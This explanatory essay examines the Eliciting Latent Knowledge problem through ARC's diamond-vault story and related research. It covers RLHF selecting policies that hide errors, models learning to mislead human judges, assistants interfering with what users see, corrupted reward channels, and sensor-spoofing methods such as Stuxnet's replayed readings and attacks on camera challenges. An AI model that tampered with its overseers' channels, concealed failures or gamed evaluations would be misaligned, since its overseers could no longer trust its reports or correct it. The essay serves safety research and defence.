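# Trusting a superintelligent security AI when the sensors may be hacked

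## What is the story of the guarded diamond, and what does it argue?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, published the problem under this name in December 2021. Its report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), explained the problem through a story about a diamond in a vault. Seven months later, the writer Scott Alexander retold the story for a general audience in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). He concluded that if a person can never be sure of her cameras, her only remedy is to make the AI tell her the truth.

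Christiano and colleagues begin with a larger problem, in which cameras show happy humans regardless of what is really happening. They offer the diamond in its vault as a simplified caricature of that kind of case.

### The vault

The owner of a diamond keeps it in a building full of sensors and actuators (parts that a computer can move or switch). Someone who knew how to combine them could stop very sophisticated robbers, but the owner does not know how, so she has an AI operate the building. She can watch the room through a camera.

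Engineers train such an AI rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They run a large network of adjustable numbers on many examples, score its outputs, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers to improve the scores. A score that grades results as good or bad is called a reward.

The main component of ARC's vault is the *predictor*. Given the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. A search procedure runs the predictor on many action sequences. Humans label predicted videos as good or bad, another model learns to imitate their labels, and the vault carries out a sequence whose predicted video that model labels good.

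So the humans judge each plan by its predicted video. They can follow a few of the plans move by move, but many are far too complicated, and the machine is useful largely because it can find defences that its owner could never have designed. But it might also find a long, unreadable sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Alexander gives the simple example of taping a photo of the diamond to the front of the lens.

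A *channel* is anything that carries information about the world to the human, such as a camera, a sensor, a log or a message. *Tampering* means changing what a channel shows without making the corresponding change in the world. It does not require anyone to touch the equipment. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the original report, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, and the camera keeps working normally. A person the owner sends to look is also a channel, because the owner receives only that person's account. Christiano and colleagues note that in the worst case the vault incapacitates the visitor and writes the account itself.

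### A score that depends on the picture

A machine built to guard a diamond can help lose it because its plans are scored only on predicted video. Let *v(a)* be the video that the predictor forecasts if the vault carries out plan *a*, and let *J* be the score that humans give a video. The search looks for a plan with a high value of *J(v(a))*. That expression does not include whether the diamond is still in the room. If plan *a* guards the diamond, plan *b* conceals its loss, and the two predicted videos are the same, both plans get the same score and the search has no basis for choosing *a* over *b*.

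The tampering plan may even come out ahead of real protection, because real protection can fail against a clever thief, whereas a photo on a lens goes on looking like a diamond. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a precise version of this argument, a calculation by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. With the box, the agent collects the maximum reward of 1; without it, the agent averages some *r* below 1. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Then choosing the box has a value of at least *p*, and declining it has a value of at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). As the agent explores and *p* climbs towards 1, the first quantity approaches 1 and the second approaches *r*, so the agent takes the box. If *r* is 0.9, this happens, at the latest, once *p* passes about 0.91. The agent needs no malice to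 do this, only a reward that it computes from what it observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a variant with diamonds, in which an agent rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected feeds its own reward function fake observations of them.

Those agents are hypothetical, but a small real case predates the vault story by four years. Paul Christiano worked on both. In the experiments behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and a simulated robot learned from their choices. One robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. The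 case shows that ordinary training can find such a trick without anyone planning it. It doesn't support the further idea that the trick will go unnoticed, since the researchers noticed this one and fixed it easily.

The AI can get a good score whether a thief or the AI itself tampers with the camera. In Alexander's first example, a simulated thief tapes the photo to the camera during a training run and leaves with the diamond. The human observer sees a safe diamond and gives a good rating, so training shifts the AI towards helping thieves who tape photos to cameras. Alexander warns against describing this as a thief outwitting the AI. The AI might be able to stop him easily, but it was only ever a "reward-getting machine", and helping the thief gets more reward than thwarting him. In another version there is no clever thief, and the AI itself finds a way to alter the camera image while trying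 out its levers at random.

The two can also fool the sensors together without any agreement between them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the vault as short computer programs. The vault is a list that holds an object named Diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each get a few lines of code. Three checks then test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one example, the protector's lines rewrite the vault's own functions so that it always reports the right shine and always prints "Diamond". The robber's line then removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, so all three checks pass.

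### Asking the predictor

ARC's proposal starts from the predictor's correct forecast. Suppose a plan ends with a thief taking the diamond while a photo taped over the camera shows it still in place. A predictor whose computation reflected the theft but not the photo would have forecast an image of an empty pedestal. This predictor forecast an image of the diamond, so something in its computation must reflect the photo. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, in quotation marks because they have no formal definition of knowledge.

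*Latent knowledge* is what the AI represents about the world that the human cannot see through her channels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) specifies that "latent" means hidden from the person asking the questions; the AI need not have observed the fact directly either. The paper distinguishes two ways in which an AI may know more than a human. It may have access to something the human lacks, as the astronomer Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope, after others had only inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Or it may infer more from the same material, as when a drone streams its laser range measurements to a person who receives every data point but cannot interpret them. The vault, as ARC describes it, is mostly a case of inference, because the owner has access to the same camera feed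 and list of actions as the predictor but cannot work out what the actions will do.

To get at this knowledge, ARC would add a second output, or "head", to the predictor. A head draws on the computation of the whole network but has its own training goal. Alexander gives the example of a chess program with one head rewarded when black wins and another rewarded when white wins, both using everything the network has learned about chess. In the vault, the new head is the *reporter*, which is trained to answer human questions using what the predictor has computed. Before the vault acts, somebody asks the reporter whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. If the predicted video shows a diamond but the reporter's answer is no, the humans discard the plan, and they don't have to understand how the trick would have worked. This works only if the reporter translates the predictor's conclusions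 rather than repeating what a human would conclude from the video.

### Alexander's conclusion

In Alexander's version, the AI learns by trial and error over millions of simulated break-ins. It does badly at first, then improves and begins to build traps that nobody designed. Eventually a thief reaches the diamond and seems to vanish. By then, the humans have long since stopped following the AI's methods. They look at the picture at the end of each simulation and press a lever to reward or punish it.

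In ARC's version, the predictor only forecasts, and the harm comes from the search, which picks out forecasts that look good. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a forum analysis of the problem, explicitly assumes that the predictor makes predictions and does not actively try to mislead anyone. Alexander's change matters because his security AI both holds the knowledge and earns reward from a false picture. He therefore relies more heavily on the separate head, which shares the AI's memory but is trained to tell the truth.

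Alexander then dismisses the obvious fixes, such as giving the human raters a 3D model of the whole room or hiring a very good security expert to protect the camera. He calls them too boring to be worth ARC's time, because the vault is a metaphor for a wider class of situations, including language models that lie to their users. So he asks the reader to imagine living in "Security Hell", where a human can never be fully sure that nobody has hacked her channels, but the AI can. There, he writes, "Your only solution is to somehow make the AI tell you the truth."

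ARC's claim is weaker than Alexander's. Christiano and colleagues recommend setting up many independent sensors and say only that they do not want to rely on them. They also mention an option that Alexander's sentence rules out: not building AIs that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. They set this option aside because, if such AIs turn out to be very effective, somebody will have strong incentives to deploy them anyway.

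### The argument in steps

Stories of this kind make an argument vivid and at the same time hard to assess, so it helps to write the argument out.

1. What the owner believes about the diamond rests on what reaches her through channels.
2. Any channel may be false in a way that she cannot detect.
3. The AI knows whether the diamond is safe.
4. Apart from her channels and the AI's knowledge, there is no third source from which she could find out.
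5. Therefore she can learn whether the diamond is safe only if the AI reports honestly what it knows.

The word "only" in the conclusion means that every other method fails. Without it, the conclusion would be that an honest AI would greatly help someone with doubtful cameras, which few people would dispute. Alexander gets the stronger result by stipulating that premises 2 and 3 are true in Security Hell. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but the conclusion applies to an actual vault or AI system only as far as the premises hold there, and each of them is open to question.

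Premise 2 could mean that any single channel could be false, or that all of them could be false at once and still agree. The second claim does not follow from the first. Each of ten cameras might be hackable even if nobody could hack all ten at once and keep their pictures consistent. The argument needs the second claim, so *Core assumptions of ELK* lists the assumption that someone can fool any combination of sensors.

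Premise 3 has to connect honesty to truthfulness, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it states what the AI considers most probable, and *truthful* if it matches the world. The owner wants the truth about her diamond, and an honest AI will tell her that only if its best guess is correct. An honest AI that the thief has also fooled would be no use to her.

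The story contains an exception to premise 4. When a plan is simple, the owner can read the list of actions and see that nothing in it touches the camera or the diamond. The premise can be true only of plans she cannot follow, and even then only if she has no independent way to test what the AI tells her.

The premises may also undermine the remedy. The AI's answer reaches the owner through a channel, so by premise 2 it too may be false in a way that she cannot detect. Her confidence in the answer must therefore come from something else. In ARC's first proposal, it comes from training the reporter on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and humans can tell with confidence what happened. But those humans also relied on channels, which had to be sound. If premise 2 allows no exceptions, the owner cannot rely on even an honest reporter, just as she cannot rely on the cameras.

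## Why can the human not tell from the picture whether the diamond is safe?

A picture of the diamond is evidence that the diamond is safe only if the owner would be less likely to see that picture with the diamond gone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, makes this exact. In terms of odds:

odds after the picture = odds before the picture × P(picture | safe) ÷ P(picture | lost)

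Here P(picture | safe) is the probability of seeing this picture if the diamond is safe, and P(picture | lost) is the probability of seeing it if the diamond is gone. The picture affects the result only through the ratio of the first to the second, called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the owner starts out 99% sure that the diamond is safe, which is odds of 99 to 1, and that one thief in ten manages to fake the picture. A picture of a diamond is then ten times as likely when the diamond is safe as when it is gone, so seeing one raises her odds to 990 to 1, or 99.9%. But if the camera would show a diamond either way, the picture has probability 1 in both cases, and her odds stay at 99 to 1. Watching for longer doesn't help, because each further frame also multiplies the odds by 1.

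She is still 99% sure that the diamond is safe, and she may be right to be. The calculation shows only that her confidence can't come from the picture, so it must come from something else, such as the thickness of the walls or the rarity of thieves. If it comes from years of footage from the same camera that showed nothing wrong, it is unfounded, because the footage would have looked the same even if the diamond had been stolen.

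A perfect reasoner could work out from the vault's list of actions whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe in the picture. But if the owner can't follow the plan, she still can't tell which is true, even with the list.

### What a search does to the odds

So her judgment depends entirely on the prior, the probability she gave to the diamond being safe before she looked. A good prior can become unreliable when the vault searches for the plan with the best-looking video. Suppose the vault considers 1,000 plans whose predicted videos all look safe. Of these, 900 protect the diamond and 100 tamper with the camera. If the vault picked a plan at random, it would be wrong 10% of the time. But it picks the plan with the best-looking video, so if tampering yields slightly better videos than protection does, it will be wrong every time. Even one tampering plan in 1,000 would be enough if its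 video looked best.

The vault usually picks a tampering plan even when tampering gives the picture a much smaller advantage. If each safe plan's picture gets a random score between 0 and 100, and each tampering plan's picture gets one between 0 and 101, tampering looks better by only half a point on average. The best-looking of the 1,000 plans is still a tampering plan about two times in three. A more powerful search, which considers more plans, is more likely to pick tampering. If the vault searches only ten plans, nine safe and one tampering, it picks the tampering plan 11% of the time. If it searches 10,000 in the same proportion, it picks a tampering plan practically every time.

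The picture is as informative as before, but a probability based on plans in general is the wrong prior for a plan that a search picked because its picture looked good. The human could correct for this selection if she knew how common tampering was and how well it scored, but she can't learn either from the videos.

### Training on what people can see

Training can select for appearances in the same way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the simulated robot hand, is now commonly used to tune chatbots. A model learns to predict which of two outputs people will choose, and training then adjusts the AI to score well with that model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF produces when the people see only part of what happened.

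In this model, the AI sees the full state of its world, while the human sees only observations. She forms a belief about the events behind those observations and uses it to estimate how good the episode was. When she compares two episodes, she tends to pick the one with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably when the estimates are further apart. Someone who chooses in this noisy way is called *Boltzmann-rational*.

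A policy is a rule for how the AI acts. Let *T* be a policy's true average value and *A* its average value as it appears to this human. If each state always produces the same observation, and the human supplies unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest *A*.

The human can err in two directions. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its episodes look better than they are, counting zero for those that don't. Its underestimation error is the corresponding average for episodes that look worse than they are. Lang and colleagues then define two faults, each relative to some reference policy:

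- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a larger overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a smaller underestimation error and a lower true value. It pays a real cost to make its work look as good as it is.

One example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

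The main theorem compares a truly best policy that does not look best with a policy that RLHF selects even though it is not truly best. If observations are deterministic, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. This follows because *A* − *T* equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error for any policy. The RLHF policy has a higher *A* and a lower *T*, so its difference is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher *A* is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower *T* is overjustification.

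One of the paper's examples has an AI install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The human sees only the log. The AI can install CUDA with normal logging, install it with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip it. Working drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA another 10. A failed installation costs 5 points, or 6 if the AI hides the failure, because the human dislikes that. Let the installation succeed half the time. When the log contains no message about CUDA, the human thinks it equally likely that the AI skipped CUDA and that it hid a failure. The paper's formulas then give these values:

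| Policy | Success | Failure, true value | Failure, apparent value | Average, true | Average, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is actually half a point worse but looks a full point better to the human, so RLHF selects it, as it did when Lang and colleagues ran a simulation with these settings. RLHF would stop selecting it only if the human thought the chance of a concealed failure was above five in six.

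A more suspicious human can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which has a value of 1. A human who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will value that policy at −4.4. RLHF then selects a policy that attempts CUDA with full logging, which shows the human that nothing is hidden but has a true value of −2.5, 3.5 points below the best policy.

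A better remedy might be to tell the learning algorithm what the human could and could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings and got the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method failed in the setting shown in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors. The algorithm therefore cannot learn from the human's choices how she values one kind of success relative to the other.

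The human in these proofs is an idealisation, as the paper acknowledges, because no real person holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. The result also depends on her not knowing the AI's policy. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaves, apparent and true value would coincide even if she observed nothing, because she could calculate the outcome herself. The vault's owner can't do this for plans she doesn't understand.

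### When an assistant with the same goals alters the picture

In the CUDA example, the AI benefits from the human's mistakes. But Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an AI with exactly the owner's goals would sometimes interfere with her channels.

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant pursue the same reward, but only the human knows exactly what it is. In the version Emmons and colleagues study, each also sees only part of the world. An action of the assistant *interferes with observations* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it,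 without knowing the true state of the world.

A shared goal often gives the assistant a reason to keep the human informed. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine that keeps no logs, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5 points. So the best assistant turns logging on, which lets her see when the installation has failed.

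In another example, the best assistant has to hide information from the user. She asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. Only the assistant knows which are compatible. It can't tell her, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. There are 1,024 ways to do this, including removing nothing. The assistant's best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that she can install any version she sees without needing to know that the assistant changed the list.

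This result holds only if the assistant has private information, since otherwise some optimal solution involves no interference. The assistant must also lack a free and unlimited way to send her messages, because with one it could tell her which version to install. Emmons and colleagues doubt that ordinary text messages remove the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and the two sides may misunderstand each other.

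The definition also considers only one action at a time. A shortened list gives less information to a user who knows nothing about the assistant's habits, but a user who knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions can infer that the remaining ones are compatible, which the full list didn't show. If interference is defined over whole policies instead of single actions, there is provably always an optimal solution that avoids it.

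Further incentives appear when the human does not play her part perfectly:

- *Learning her preferences.* An assistant that will later choose a machine for the user can disguise a choice between two similar machines as a choice between two different kinds, and learn from her answer which kind she prefers. This incentive goes away if she can tell the assistant what she wants and it can send her messages in turn.
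- *Sparing her a mistake.* A user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. If she errs more often when the stakes look small, she does slightly better with the summary, averaging about 3.93 points against 3.86 for one level of error.

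An altered picture therefore does not by itself prove that the AI's goals differ from the vault owner's. Even if their goals match, the picture is no more reliable. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy keeps well-calibrated beliefs even under interference, meaning that things she considers 80% likely happen 80% of the time. She is less certain than she could be but not systematically wrong, which is why they avoid the word "deception". An owner who does not know the policy has no such guarantee.

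### An experiment with human judges, and the dispute over it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They used two small language models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

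For the reading task, 35 people recruited from a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without telling participants which version they were judging. For the reading task, they trained with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and the other from general chatbot preferences.

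In the table, the error rate is the share of all judgements that were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that participants accepted as correct, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Error rate before → after | False positives before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
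| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Participants approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. They checked the trained models' outputs just as carefully. On the reading task they used the full three minutes with both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the participants' simple tests but failed harder ones.

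The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the training was very unusual. The code cut the reading passages to 482 tokens, and they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer held enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward only how an argument sounded.

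They then retrained on the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original run had stayed at about 50%, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. Chandna and colleagues blame that pattern entirely on the missing text, but their control run fits this explanation poorly. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. The older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning may therefore also have contributed.

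*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many developers cut long texts in training and that withholding the passage imitates human judges who have no time to check it. The critics say in the same post that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

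They did not repeat the human part of the study, so its error rates remain a valid measure of how people judged those particular outputs. They have weakened the claim that normal training produces such outputs, but they accept that the general risk is real. They say that models in deployed products have learned from user feedback, rather than from the feedback of paid annotators, to mislead people.

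The participants' position also differed from the owner's because the passage in front of them contained the evidence that an answer was wrong. People without a time limit had found that evidence, since their judgements supplied the correct answers. The likelihood ratio was close to 1 for someone with three minutes, but not for someone who read everything.

### Would a more attentive person notice?

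Christiano and colleagues raise the objection that attentive people might notice a sign that something is wrong. In Bayes' rule, attention moves the likelihood ratio away from 1. Suppose nine in ten tampered videos contain a flaw that a careful viewer would catch, and genuine videos never do. A flawless video is then ten times as likely when the diamond is safe as when the video has been tampered with, so seeing one raises the owner's odds that the diamond is safe from 99:1 to 990:1. If only one in ten tampered videos contains such a flaw, the odds rise only to 110:1.

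The objection therefore holds when tampering leaves a trace in the channel that the viewer can find in the time she has. A photo taped to a lens, for example, may not change with the light in the room. The simulated robot hand of 2017 only seemed to grasp its object, but this trick also left a trace, and the researchers caught it. The faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study were harder to catch. The trace was in the code, but people often could not find it with ten minutes and a few simple tests.

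Looking closely at the picture doesn't help if a theft leaves no visible trace. If a robber swaps the diamond for an identical-looking fake between two frames, the camera accurately shows the fake, and even the most careful viewer can't tell that the diamond is gone.

Search also undermines careful evaluation. If attentive evaluators reject 90 of the 100 tampering plans in the earlier set of 1,000, ten remain beside 900 safe ones. A random pick is then wrong about 1% of the time instead of 10%, and with the half-point advantage from before, the search's error rate falls from two in three to about one in ten. But if those ten plans produce better pictures than all the safe ones, the search still picks one of them every time, and these are the plans whose flaws the evaluators could not see.

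Christiano and colleagues answer the objection in two ways. First, care might happen to be enough against a particular very sophisticated system, but they want training methods that work in the worst case. Second, they think it is dangerous and unstable to need ever more protection against one's own vault. The first answer allows that some vaults may tamper only in ways clumsy enough to catch. But the owner could not learn from watching that hers is one of them, because a vault that never tampers and one that tampers perfectly would give her the same clean footage.

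## When can more sensors or independent tests settle the matter?

An owner who cannot tell from her camera whether the vault is tampering with it could add another source of information, such as a scale under the pedestal. If the scale reads zero while the camera shows a diamond, something is wrong. The argument from Security Hell then fails unless an attacker could falsify all her channels at once and keep them consistent. Whether an attacker could do this in a real building depends on how many channels the attacker can reach, and control engineers and computer scientists have worked out the threshold.

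### How many false sensors the others can correct

Suppose an owner puts five scales under a diamond that weighs 10 grams. A thief takes the diamond but keeps two of the scales reading 10. The other three read 0, so if the owner knows that at most two scales can be wrong, she can conclude that the diamond is gone. But if the thief falsifies three scales, they read 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the majority is wrong. No other way of combining the readings would help her, because she would see the same five readings if the diamond were in place and two scales had broken.

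Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of this result. They consider a plant whose condition is a list of numbers, such as temperatures and pressures, that change according to known linear equations. Each sensor measures some combination of these numbers. The attacker controls a fixed set of at most *q* sensors and can make them show anything. The owner can be sure of recovering the plant's true condition if and only if, for any two different starting conditions, more than 2*q* sensors would each give different readings at some point while she watches.

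To see why, suppose conditions A and B produce different readings on only 2*q* sensors. Half of those sensors show the readings expected under A, and the other half show those expected under B. Either the plant is in condition A and the attacker controls the second half, or it is in condition B and the attacker controls the first half. Both explanations fit all the readings and require only *q* false sensors.

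An attacker who controls half the sensors can always prevent the owner from working out the plant's true condition. If the attacker controls fewer than half, the owner can work it out for almost every set of equations describing the plant, so she can correct for two false sensors out of five, or four out of ten. Taking more rounds of readings can increase the number of false sensors she can correct for, but only until there are as many rounds as variables describing the plant's condition.

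The calculation can be hard in practice. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, and no known way of doing this stays fast for large systems in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it works only under a stricter condition. The result also assumes that the owner knows the equations. The vault's owner has none for a machine whose plans she cannot follow, so she can use the result only for simple arrangements such as five scales under one stone.

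If she only wants a warning, she can do better than a majority vote by raising the alarm whenever the five scales disagree. The thief must then falsify all five, but she will also get more false alarms. If each scale breaks down on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, five scales give a false alarm on about 5% of days, and a hundred scales on about 63%.

### When several computers have to agree

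In a large vault, perhaps no single person reads every sensor. Several computers might instead exchange readings and decide together whether to sound the alarm, and a hijacked computer could send different values to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models this situation as generals, some of them traitors, camped around a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

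With unsigned messages, the generals can guarantee this only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. For example, suppose a commander has two lieutenants. The first receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat if ordered to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

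Coping with one traitor takes four generals, and coping with two takes seven. This requirement is stricter than the one for sensors because traitors can tell each listener something different. An owner who reads all five scales herself can correct for two false ones, but five generals cannot cope with two traitors.

Unforgeable signatures remove this advantage. If the commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a method that uses signed messages and works for any number of traitors.

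But a signature proves only who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, not that the message is true. If a thief tapes a photo over the lens, the camera will attach a valid signature to a picture of the photo. Lamport and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their methods ensure that all the working computers use the same value from a faulty input device, even if that value is meaningless. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. The owner then has to ask how separate the devices are.

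### Why two sensors can be worth as much as ten

Suppose the vault has ten sensors and a thief has a 10% chance of hacking each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, all ten readings are false in one case in ten billion. But suppose the sensors share a network, and the thief has a 1% chance of taking it over and falsifying every reading. Then all ten are false in at least 1% of cases, about a hundred million times as often. Adding ten more sensors to the same network would make almost no difference.

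Two independent sensors, each with a 10% chance of giving a false reading, will also both be wrong once in 100 cases, so they protect the owner about as well as the ten on the network. By the likelihood argument, ten matching readings from that network can multiply her odds by at most 100.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, exploited this kind of shared weakness. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and security researchers who analyzed its code found that it recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the operators during the sabotage. The operators' many readings came through industrial controllers that the worm had taken over, so one attack could falsify them together. A vibration sensor with its own wiring would have been outside the worm's reach and might have revealed the sabotage.

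Separate wiring does not make the vault's sensors independent, because the AI that runs the building can affect all of them. The figure of one in ten billion assumes that ten attacks succeed or fail independently by chance. But a search over plans will pick one that falsifies all ten sensors if that plan's readings look best. A sensor is independent in the sense the owner needs only if the AI cannot affect it or its connection to her.

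Even ten sensors that the AI can't tamper with may all miss the same theft. A fake diamond of the right weight would give the right reading on any number of working scales. In the short programs by Roger and colleagues, a rock passed the hardness test because it was as hard as the diamond. The owner therefore needs sensors that measure different properties, so that a substitute has to match the diamond in all of them.

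### When a learner can find out which signals are false

Each of these results assumes a limit on how many channels are false. It would be more useful if the owner, or a machine acting for her, could learn the limit from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when that is possible. In its model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but in some states it observes a false reward. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

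If the true rewards and the errors could be anything, no learning method reliably earns high true rewards. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards per step add up to 1, such as 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but it has equal reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

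Knowing that only a few states are corrupt may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, yet an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true rewards settles in the worst state. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can earn 0.99 points less per step than an agent that knew the true rewards. This happens because the agent learns about each state only while it is there, so no observation from elsewhere can contradict a corrupt state's falsely high reward.

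The agent does much better if it can observe the reward of one state from another, for example by watching an expert choose between them or by asking a person for a careful judgement. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. If the agent can observe only the reward of the state it is in, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If it can observe both rewards from either state, and sees 0 and 1 both times, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would mean that both states are corrupt.

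In general, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if at most *q* states are corrupt and it can observe each reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, as the owner did with her five scales.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that without such a limit, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. This is premise 2 of the vault argument in its full form, and no amount of data can refute it. The limit has to come from knowledge of how the system was built. For example, the laboratory where engineers made the agent might be a safe state, if they have made it virtually certain that nothing there can falsify the agent's observations.

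The paper also describes a remedy that needs no extra observers, in which the agent chooses at random among options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. This works better when good options far outnumber corrupt ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, a random choice would pick a tampering plan far less often than a search for the best-looking video. But the agent gives up some of the benefit of searching and still needs some idea of how common the corrupt options are.

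### Showing a camera a random code

Besides comparing readings, the owner can change something in the scene and check that her channels show the change. In *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, Valente and Cárdenas (2015) tested a version of this that should defeat a replay of old footage. They placed a screen in the camera's view. A separate computer, the verifier, displayed a new random string on the screen every three seconds and looked for the same string in the footage it received. Switching a lamp on and off would not be enough, because an attacker could save a picture of each state and send whichever was needed.

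They tried the strings both as ordinary text and as QR codes. Without an attack, the verifier could read 97–100% of the QR codes that held up to 200 characters, and it never failed more than twice in a row in the tests. They then tried several attacks on a camera under the attacker's control:

- *Replaying old footage.* The verifier caught this at once. In the text version, the match between the expected string and the one in the picture fell from about 89% to under 4%.
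- *Making the code unreadable for a moment.* With QR codes, the attacker could gain about nine seconds before the alarm went off. Valente and Cárdenas estimate that a faster change of codes and a stricter alarm would cut this to about two seconds. With plain text, the attacker could not send even one bad frame unnoticed.
- *Putting the current code into old footage.* The code is then correct, so reading it reveals nothing. Valente and Cárdenas turned to image forensics, and in a single demonstration the altered area stood out clearly.

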